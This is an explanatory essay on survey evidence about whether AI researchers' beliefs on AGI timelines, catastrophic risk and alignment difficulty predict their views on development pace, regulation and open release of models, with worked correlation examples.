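# Do AI researchers' beliefs about AI predict their policy preferences? The survey evidence

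## The question, and how a survey can answer it

For about a decade, researchers have surveyed the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these surveys collect forecasts of when machines will match human abilities and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Fewer also collect views on policy, such as whether governments should regulate AI more strictly, whether companies should develop it more slowly, and whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use.

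A common assumption is that people favour more restrictive AI policy the more strongly they believe any of three things: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) will arrive soon, that the risks of AI are high, or that it is hard to make an advanced system pursue the goals its makers intend. The policy analyst Will Rinehart recorded an everyday version of this assumption in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024). In about a dozen meetings, people who worried about AI told him similar stories. They had worked on the technology or close to it, seen how fast it was improving, learned about the risk of human extinction, and now wanted "guardrails".

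If beliefs about AI drive policy views, policy disputes are largely about facts, and better evidence on how fast AI is improving or how well people can control it should bring the sides closer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, put some faith in such evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call on governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, through research funding, monitoring of AI use and joint projects between researchers who disagree. But they also describe each outlook on AI as a mutually reinforcing set of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of evidence and possibly values. Someone with such an outlook could take in a good deal of new evidence without changing their policy views.

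If the assumption fails, evidence about AI may do little to settle the disputes, because people disagree about something else, such as the burden of proof. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* says the blogger Scott Alexander wants to prevent harms before they arise, as with nuclear plants, while it cites the policy writer Dean Ball for the view that society should wait for concrete evidence of specific risks. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* describes a related split, in which worried people offer a chain of reasoning and unworried people ask for empirical evidence or a proven theorem before they will pay attention. People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Rinehart holds that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks, so a high risk estimate would not by itself move him towards restriction.

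People with opposite beliefs about AI can favour similar policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI as a mere tool but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, on the ground that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries advance. All of this evidence is argument and anecdote. It shows that people's policy views do not always match their beliefs about AI, but we can learn how often this happens only by surveying the same people on both.

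### The people and their beliefs

The largest surveys are of machine learning researchers, who design and study systems that learn from data. Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues argued in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that these researchers' views matter for governance because they influence AI through their work, their advocacy and their choice of employer. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed such researchers since 2016. For its latest round, it sent invitations in December 2024 to researchers who had published in six leading venues, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The Hungarian business site Portfolio covered this round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). At University College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers with AI papers in an online repository in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers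 worried about?* (2026).

AI safety staff work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, so the two groups overlap. To separate the groups, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 respondents what they currently worked on and sorted most of them into academics, industry professionals and safety researchers.

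Forecasters put numerical probabilities on future events. Some qualify through accuracy in forecasting tournaments, others through knowledge of AI. *Introducing LEAP* describes a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks panel members for the probability of scenarios such as AI compressing years of research into days or weeks by 2030.

These groups have answered questions on three beliefs. The first is the timeline, the date by which a respondent expects AI to reach a stated level of capability, usually with 50% probability. AI Impacts asks for the year in which the probability of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, reaches 50%. The answers depend heavily on the milestone. According to Portfolio, the 50% year in the latest round was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence but 2098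 for the automation of every occupation.

Definitions of AGI vary just as widely. Field told respondents that it meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, summarised in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), used a less demanding definition: a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. O'Donovan and colleagues left the term undefined and asked whether AGI is inevitable, which doesn't show when respondents expect it, since someone can think AGI is inevitable but a century away.

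A risk estimate is the probability that a respondent gives to a stated catastrophe. The AI Impacts wording covers human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so a respondent who answers 10% may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction. In conversation, people often call this number p(doom) and often don't define the event. Rinehart quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who considers the number meaningless when the event is undefined.

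Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, and alignment difficulty is how hard a respondent thinks that task is. This belief is separate from the risk estimate. A researcher may think alignment is very hard but the risk is low because AGI is far off, or that alignment is easy but the risk is high because criminals or governments will misuse systems that do exactly what their users want. Field asked about alignment difficulty indirectly, for example by asking whether respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

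The question does not depend on whether these beliefs are correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, but even a mistaken forecast can shape what a person wants governments to do.

### Policy preferences

A policy preference is a view about what someone should do. The surveys have measured preferences on pace, regulation and open release.

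Preferred pace is how fast a respondent wants AI to develop, not how fast they expect it to. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. A respondent who disagrees may want a slowdown or may be content with the present speed. Cybernews separated these answers. Its choices included slowing down, a temporary pause and the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Field asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers: "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and as fast as possible.

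Views on regulation are harder to rank on a single scale from loose to strict, because people can want rules without wanting restrictions on who may build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor support whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, but oppose licences for building powerful systems. Some proposals also combine several measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligent systems outright. A respondent's support for the whole bill does not show which part they cared about.

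Open release means publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour), its code or its methods so that anyone can use them. If beliefs about AI predict policy preferences, people who fear AI more should want less open release. Narayanan and Kapoor list open releases among the policies that help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But the worried people Rinehart met disagreed about open source. Some thought it increased the risk of extinction, while others saw it as a useful corrective. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether advanced models should be open source but did not define "open source", just as they did not define AGI, so their respondents may have had different things in mind.

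### Correlation and variance explained

Statistically, a belief predicts a policy view if knowing a person's answer about the belief lets you guess their answer about policy better than you could without it. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, an analyst works out how far each answer is above or below the average for that question, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread), then multiplies each respondent's two results together and averages the products. The correlation is positive if people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below average on the other. A correlation near zero means there is little or no straight-line relation between the answers.

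The sign of the correlation depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Under the assumption, support for restriction should correlate positively with risk estimates and negatively with the expected year of AGI, since a later year means less urgency.

The square of r, called R² or variance explained, is the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. If the correlation between risk estimates and support for regulation were 0.25, differences in risk estimates would account for about 6% of the variation in support (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). The rest would be related to other things, including chance. At r = 0.5 the share is 25%. Using one answer to predict the other multiplies the typical error by √(1 − r²), which reduces it by about 3% at r = 0.25 and 13% at r = 0.5. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore a real but weak guide to any one person's views. Field used 0.25 as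 the cut-off for drawing a line between two answers in a map of respondents' opinions.

Some studies put several predictors, such as risk estimates, age and political outlook, into one model. R² is then the share of variation they jointly explain, not the square of any single r. The measured link is usually weaker than the true one when answers are careless or inconsistent (low reliability) or when most of the sample agrees (range restriction).

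### Averages, group gaps and individual associations

Survey reports often print two percentages side by side and leave the reader to connect them. Imagine a survey of 100 researchers in which 70 expect AI to be dangerous and 70 favour regulation. It is tempting to conclude that the 70 who are afraid are the 70 who want rules. The two totals are compatible with very different patterns:

| Pattern | Both | Expect danger only | Favour regulation only | Neither | r |
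|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −0.43 |
| No relation | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Complete overlap | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

In the middle row, 70% of researchers favour regulation whether or not they expect danger (49 of the 70 who do and 21 of the 30 who do not). Knowing whether a researcher expects danger therefore does not help predict their policy view, even though most researchers expect danger and most favour regulation. In the top row, researchers who expect danger are less likely to favour regulation than those who do not.

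Real polls come close to this example. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, which The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries. At least 46% must have given both answers, because the two percentages add up to 146%. If the answers were unrelated, about 53% would have given both. We can't tell from the two percentages alone whether people who gave one answer were more likely to give the other.

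A difference between groups is more informative because it shows how two answers are related. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), for example, reported that Americans who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Such a gap can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and still be tiny. O'Donovan and colleagues used the customary 5% threshold when comparing what different groups worry about. If 52% of 2,000 researchers who expect AGI soon favoured a slowdown, against 48% of 2,000 who expect it late, the gap would pass that threshold. Yet the correlation, r, would be only 0.04, and the belief would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in support for a slowdown.

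Gaps between occupations need even more care. Suppose that 90 of 100 safety researchers expect danger and 90 want a slowdown, while 30 of 100 industry researchers expect danger and 30 want a slowdown. Suppose also that the two answers are unrelated within each occupation, so that knowing whether a researcher expects danger doesn't help predict whether they want a slowdown. The pooled sample of 200 still has a correlation of about 0.38, produced entirely by occupation or whatever led people into it.

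The most direct way to test the assumption is to check whether individuals' beliefs about AI are associated with their policy preferences. This requires each person's answers to both questions, and ideally enough other information to compare people with similar occupations and backgrounds.

Even a strong association would not show that the belief came before the policy view. A researcher who already distrusts technology companies may find high risk estimates more convincing, and an employer, a circle of friends or a political outlook may shape both the belief and the policy view. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that the test they used for their own comparisons can show that proportions differ but not what causes the difference. To learn which came first, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or run an experiment that changes a belief and then measures whether the policy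 view changes too.

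## What large surveys of AI researchers show about beliefs and the pace of development

Of the large surveys, the one from University College London comes closest to a direct test. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers both whether AGI is inevitable and whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", then compared the answers. Contrary to the common assumption, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour rapid development.

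### Belief in AGI and support for speed

To find respondents, the team collected 43,325 papers that appeared in the repository between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them and kept the survey open for a month from 20 June 2024. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. Some were social scientists who study AI, or scientists from other fields who use it as a tool, so the sample is broader than the AI Impacts sample.

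O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed with a series of statements instead of asking for forecasts. They argue that asking for a date or a probability hides how uncertain and divided scientists are. In their survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it, which leaves about three in ten in the middle. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's full report on the survey, lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings.

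O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) report that respondents who believe in AGI were "much more likely" to favour speed, and that the difference was statistically significant. They show the breakdown in a chart but give no percentages in the text. The overall totals still limit how strong the link can be. The table below shows four hypothetical splits that would each give a total of 29% in favour of speed. The calculation of r treats each answer as yes or no.

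| Believers in AGI who favour speed | Everyone else who favours speed | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5% | 27.5% | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 34% | 24% | 0.11 | 1% |
| 39% | 19% | 0.22 | 5% |
| 57% | 0% | 0.63 | 39% |

With more than 4,000 respondents, a gap of three percentage points would be statistically significant, and "much more likely" suggests a wider one. But even if 39% of believers in AGI favoured speed, compared with 19% of everyone else, belief in AGI would account for only about 5% of the variation in that preference.

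Believers in AGI were also more likely to fear it. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of believers and 1% of those who disagreed that AGI is inevitable (r ≈ 0.10). Hype was the main worry of 2% of believers and 10% of the other group (r ≈ −0.18). Because 95% of believers gave an answer other than existential risk or alignment, this fear could hardly have determined the whole group's view on speed, even though the common assumption implies that the more fearful group should have been less keen on it.

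Researchers who expect AGI may fear it, but they may also expect large gains in medicine or science, which delay would postpone. The word "inevitable" may matter too, since someone who thinks AGI will come whatever anyone does may see little point in going slowly. Doubters may favor caution because people who consider a technology oversold have little reason to rush it, and the figures on hype suggest that many doubters see AI that way. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Both questions asked for agreement, so that habit alone would make the answers correlate. O'Donovan and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

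They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized building systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 53% held both views. However, about 59% would have held both if the two answers were unrelated, so the overlap is no evidence that doubt about current approaches leads to caution about pursuing AGI.

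Most of the researchers who opposed the fastest possible development in the University College London survey did not think that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. About 40% of respondents opposed maximum speed and only 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits, so even if all of the 9% were opponents, they made up less than a quarter of that group. The other opponents may have had different reasons. Most respondents thought that the technology industry has too much influence on research priorities, and more than 65% wanted some limit on companies' freedom to train models on publicly available text and images. A researcher with those complaints could oppose maximum speed without expecting a disaster, though the paper gives no figures on whether such researchers were more likely to oppose it.

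### Risk estimates and preferred pace

AI Impacts collects the dates and probabilities that the London team avoided. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers appeared first as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), and then as a journal article with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom.

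The most useful question in the 2023 survey for studying policy views was about pace. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of the respondents, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Researchers split almost evenly between slower progress (35%) and faster progress (38%).

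Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that a cautious company or country would fall behind its rivals. Someone who would welcome slower progress everywhere might still oppose a law that slowed only their own country. The question therefore measures preferred pace but not support for any particular way of changing it.

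AI Impacts asked about risk in two ways. First, it asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. The share who gave it at least a 5% chance was 58%, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance.

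AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% among the 1,321 people who saw the basic version, 10% among the 661 who saw a version about losing control of advanced AI, and 5% among the 655 who saw a version limited to the next 100 years.

Neither version of the paper relates these risk estimates to preferred pace in its main text. If we split respondents by whether they gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and again by whether they wanted slower progress, the totals for each split alone are consistent with any correlation (r) between −0.85 and 0.62.

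The totals do show that not every researcher who sees a serious risk wants slower progress. If the people who answered the question on pace resembled the whole sample, as random assignment should ensure, at least 23% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more but did not want slower progress. That is at least two in five of those who saw a risk of that size.

One possible reason is that about 64% of respondents to the same question gave a probability above zero to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad one. Suppose a researcher gives 10% to human extinction and 30% to a rapid growth in human flourishing. Faster progress could bring either outcome closer. We could infer little about this researcher's preferred pace from their risk estimate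 alone, because it would also depend on how they weigh the two outcomes and whether they think extra time would make extinction less likely.

Groups that expect high-level machine intelligence sooner can also see both very good and very bad outcomes as more likely. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than others did. They also gave higher median probabilities than those from North America to both an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%) and extinction or disempowerment (10% against 5%).

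### What the open data could show

Anyone could run the missing test of whether respondents' beliefs predict their views on the pace of development, because Grace and colleagues posted the anonymised answers and full questionnaire on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. The main obstacle is that AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving most questions only to random subsets of respondents, so many people who answered one question were never asked another.

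The link between risk and pace is easier to test because every respondent received the question about the five outcomes. An analyst could number the answers on pace from 1 (much slower) to 5 (much faster) and correlate them with the probability of an extremely bad outcome. Ranking the respondents by that probability would be safer than using the raw percentages, since most are low and a few are very high. If the common assumption is right, the correlation should be negative. The analyst could then include the probability of an extremely good outcome to see how much hopes contribute to views on pace.

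Timelines are harder to compare with views on pace, because only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave usable forecasts of high-level machine intelligence and the forecasts came in two formats. If AI Impacts assigned the timeline question independently of the one on pace, about 62% of those who answered on pace also gave a usable forecast. Half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the others were asked for the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, which gives an estimate of the year by which that person puts the chance at 50%.

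The format of the question made a large difference to the answers. Respondents asked to supply years put a 50% chance 17 years away on average, while those asked to supply probabilities put it 34 years away. An analyst would therefore have to compare respondents within each format. Otherwise, a researcher might seem to have a long timeline only because of how the question was asked.

The papers do not state how many people answered the question on pace, but several other questions were each put to about 650 people. With that many answers, a true correlation of 0.11 between views on risk and pace would be statistically significant about four times in five. About 400 people would also have given a forecast, and with that smaller sample, a true correlation between timelines and views on pace would have to be about 0.14 to have the same chance of being detected. The data should therefore be enough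 to detect even weak correlations, unless far fewer people answered the question on pace.

### Alignment difficulty and safety research

AI Impacts asked about alignment by summarising an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Researchers who believe alignment is difficult may not want the field to turn to it now if nobody knows how to approach it, or if the systems that would cause the problem seem decades away.

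Support for safety research in general was much stronger, with 70% of 1,329 respondents saying that society should prioritise it more than it does. AI Impacts defined this research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, long-term work on existential risks, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to the answers. Respondents who want more safety research may therefore have different concerns in mind, such as extinction or models whose decisions no one can explain.

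Although 70% of respondents favoured more safety research, only 35% favoured slower AI progress, so at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want a slowdown. This is not surprising, because more safety funding would require little of most researchers, whereas slower progress could affect their own work. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a proposed pause.

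### Changes between surveys

If people favour more caution when they expect AGI sooner, support for caution should grow as timelines shorten. AI Impacts repeated several questions in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so we can at least compare the average answers.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
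| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent year for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Support for safety research rose by only two percentage points. Because just 263 people answered that question in 2022, sampling error means the true change could plausibly range from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year and the date for every occupation moved later, but support for safety research rose by 19 points, far more than sampling error would explain.

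Changes in other beliefs better fit the rise in support for safety research before 2022. Respondents in 2022 rated Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder than those in 2016 did. They also gave an extremely good outcome half the probability that the 2016 respondents gave it. That drop probably came late in the period, since a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that Grace and colleagues cite still found a median of 20%. But support for safety research did not fall from 2022 to 2023, even though the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

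This comparison is weak evidence about individuals. Each survey reached a different set of people, and AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, although respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. Respondents also said whether safety research should have more or less priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". In 2023, governments began to address AI regulation and held a summit on AI safety. A researcher who thought society had already stepped up its efforts, and wanted it to do still more, would have given the same answer in both years. So the amount of safety research people wanted could have risen even though the result stayed flat.

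Both timelines in the table shortened again in the latest round, for which Portfolio reported dates of 2042 and 2098. Preferred pace cannot be compared across the three earlier surveys because AI Impacts did not ask about it until 2023.

### Catastrophe and regulation among language researchers

In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey by Michael and colleagues asked about both catastrophe and government regulation. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part, out of a target population of 6,323. Of the participants, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

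Improve the News' *Survey*, which apparently describes the same study, reports that 41% of researchers believed in regulating AI. Neither account gives the share of respondents who both favoured regulation and considered a catastrophe plausible, or a correlation between the two views. That share could be anywhere from zero to the full 36% who considered a catastrophe plausible, so the correlation (r) could be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.90. If the answers were unrelated, about 15% of respondents would have held both views.

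According to Improve the News, nearly three quarters of the researchers also thought that AI could soon lead to revolutionary change in society. Since only 41% favoured regulation, at least about three in ten thought such change was possible but did not favour regulation. Researchers who thought AI might become very powerful therefore did not necessarily want rules for it. Some may have thought the change would be for the better, or may have doubted that governments would regulate AI well.

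The catastrophe question is also an imprecise measure of fear. Respondents judged whether a catastrophe was plausible, not how probable it was, and one might call a 1% chance plausible while another would dismiss it. So even if a correlation between these two answers were published, we could not use it to work out how high a researcher's risk estimate has to be before they start to favour regulation.

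### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

A much smaller but more recent poll found more support for slowing down. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, after warnings from current and former employees of AI companies had revived public debate about the fear of losing control of AI. Playtech reports that 39.2% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, also puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half.

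The difference between this 55% and the 35% who preferred slower progress in the 2023 AI Impacts survey does not show that researchers have changed their minds. Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems, offered a halt as an option, and reached so few people that sampling error alone could shift the result by about 10 points in either direction.

Of the respondents, 22% thought that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech does not break down the answers on pace by any of these beliefs. The overall totals imply that at least 21% of respondents both had a timeline of five years or less and supported a slowdown or halt. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 36%.

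As in the University College London survey, many respondents who wanted slower AI development did not expect AI to turn out badly. Only 29% of all respondents expected its long-term effect on humanity to be negative. Even if all of them favoured a slowdown or halt, nearly half of the people who favoured one did not expect a negative effect. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 38% of all respondents chose misuse by people, 28% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20% chose misaligned AI. Even if everyone who chose misalignment wanted a slowdown or halt, more than six in ten of the people who wanted one did not consider misalignment the greatest danger.

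## Views on open release and publication

There is little recent evidence on what researchers think about open release, and none of it relates their views to timelines, risk estimates or alignment difficulty. The 2024 University College London survey asked whether advanced models should be open source, but it collected no dates or probabilities to compare with the answers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that AI experts split in a 2025 YouCongress poll on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. Presumably neither side wanted such weapons to spread, so opponents of a ban may have doubted that it would work, or distrusted whoever would decide which models it covered. The poll result doesn't show whether they also thought AI less dangerous.

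For more detailed questions we have to go back to older surveys, from before open-weight models came close to the best closed ones.

### Openness and review among conference authors in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked the most comprehensive set of questions. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Publication was being debated at the time. OpenAI, citing the danger of malicious use, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, with the full model coming eight months after the first version.

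Each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and said how openly researchers should share each one. The scale ran from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"), and 3 meant that researchers are encouraged to share.

| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
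| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

Support for sharing was lowest for the trained model, the closest item to what people now call open weights. Just 22% of respondents thought researchers must always share it, compared with 84% for a high-level description of methods. The average respondent still wanted more than encouragement to share it. Respondents in 2019 had systems like GPT-2 in mind and might answer differently about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

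Zhang and colleagues also asked about "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. They defined this as a discussion that includes the lead and senior authors, lasts at least an hour and can change what gets published. After being reminded to consider how much of researchers' time this would take, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise it and about a third disagreed. Many respondents saw no conflict between review and openness, since at least 43% must have supported review and also believed that researchers should always share a high-level description of their methods.

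Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority than it had. The question described this research as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so the result is not directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts surveys.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether researchers who wanted more priority for safety had different views on publication. Among 257 respondents, these researchers were significantly more likely to support review, as were those who knew more about safety research. The paper reports regression coefficients but no R². A rough conversion gives a correlation of about 0.19 between safety priority and support for review, so safety priority accounts for only 3% or 4% of the variation in support.

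Among 256 respondents, safety priority had almost no correlation with the average sharing score (about 0.03). Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation is probably between −0.09 and 0.15. If concern about safety made researchers want to share less, the correlation should be clearly negative, but even a correlation of −0.09 would explain less than 1% of the variation in sharing scores.

The two results are compatible because review before publication requires only discussion. A researcher who wants every risky paper discussed first may still expect nearly all of them to be published in full.

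The openness result is weak evidence about model weights in particular. Each respondent's sharing score was the average of three items assigned by chance, and someone shown methods and results would usually score higher than someone shown code and data. These differences in assigned items produced roughly 12% of the variation in scores, far more than safety priority did. Only 143 people rated the trained model, and perhaps 100 of them also answered the safety question. With so few people, a test on that item alone would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value were at least about 0.28.

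A more basic problem with using this survey to test the common assumption is that wanting more safety research is itself a policy preference, so the models relate one policy view to another. Here too, that preference need not come from fear of a catastrophe. Respondents also gave forecasts of AI progress, but the published tables do not relate these forecasts to views on openness or review. Outsiders can't test for a relationship themselves, as they could with the AI Impacts data, because Zhang and colleagues had promised respondents privacy and could not release the data in full.

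### Releasing systems that are easy to misuse

The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 comes closer to testing whether beliefs predict policy preferences, because it asked the same people about catastrophe and about release. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 59% of those who took a side agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. The survey team meant the question to measure how responsible researchers feel for what others do with their systems, and acknowledged that it was vague about how easy the misuse must be and what form the release takes.

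The team calculated a correlation for every pair of questions and listed the 20 strongest between different sections of the survey, the weakest of which was 0.28. The questions on release and catastrophe were in different sections and their correlation is not on the list, so it can be no stronger than about 0.28 in either direction. Whether a researcher considered an AI catastrophe plausible this century therefore accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in views on release. If the correlation was +0.28, roughly 77% of those who found a catastrophe plausible would have called such a release unethical, against 49% of the rest. The list is also consistent with a much smaller gap, or a gap in the other direction.

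The same upper limit applies to the link between views on release and the belief that recent progress is moving the field towards AGI, the survey item closest to a question about timelines. It also applies to the link between views on catastrophe and views on government regulation, where the totals alone were consistent with almost any correlation.

One correlation involving release made the list, in last place. Researchers who objected to releasing easily misused systems were more likely to want their field to learn from other disciplines, such as linguistics and cognitive science (0.28). This correlation was at least as strong as the one between views on release and finding a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible.

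Another part of the paper offers slight support for the expected pattern. The team used principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that vary together, and named one set "Concern about Fast Progress". It combined the views that AGI deserves researchers' attention, that the field is moving towards it, and that releasing easily misused systems is unethical. But this set explained only 5.5% of the variation in the whole survey, and the belief that a catastrophe is plausible was not among the five answers that contributed most to it. That belief was prominent in a different set, alongside pessimism about current research.

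Respondents could agree with the question without wanting weights kept closed. A company that sells access to a system through a website but keeps the weights private has also released it publicly. Respondents who objected to easily misused systems might have objected to both kinds of release, or thought open models were no easier to misuse than closed ones.

### Open-sourcing powerful models

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked experts on AGI safety and governance about a more specific statement, that companies trying to build AGI should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe. The survey invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied in April and May 2023.

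The average answer was 1.3 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). That is clear support, but 13.7% disagreed, one of the highest rates among the 50 practices in the survey. 98% agreed that companies should review research internally for possible harms before publishing it. As in 2019, checking work before publication was more popular than restricting what is published. But the two surveys asked different people about different versions of review, so we can't read the rise from 59% to 98% as a trend.

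The statement puts the burden of proof on the developer. People could agree with it equally readily whether they think most open models would pass a reasonable safety test or none would. Schuett and colleagues labelled the item "no open-sourcing" in the survey's list but changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misconceptions. They suspect support was a little lower than for other practices because the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances.

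The survey did not collect timelines, risk estimates, or the reasons behind any answer. The seven or so people who disagreed may have thought the risks were small, or they may have thought the risks were large but that openness would reduce them.

### Misuse and concentrated power

People can rate the risks of AI as high for different reasons, and those reasons can lead them to opposite conclusions about release.

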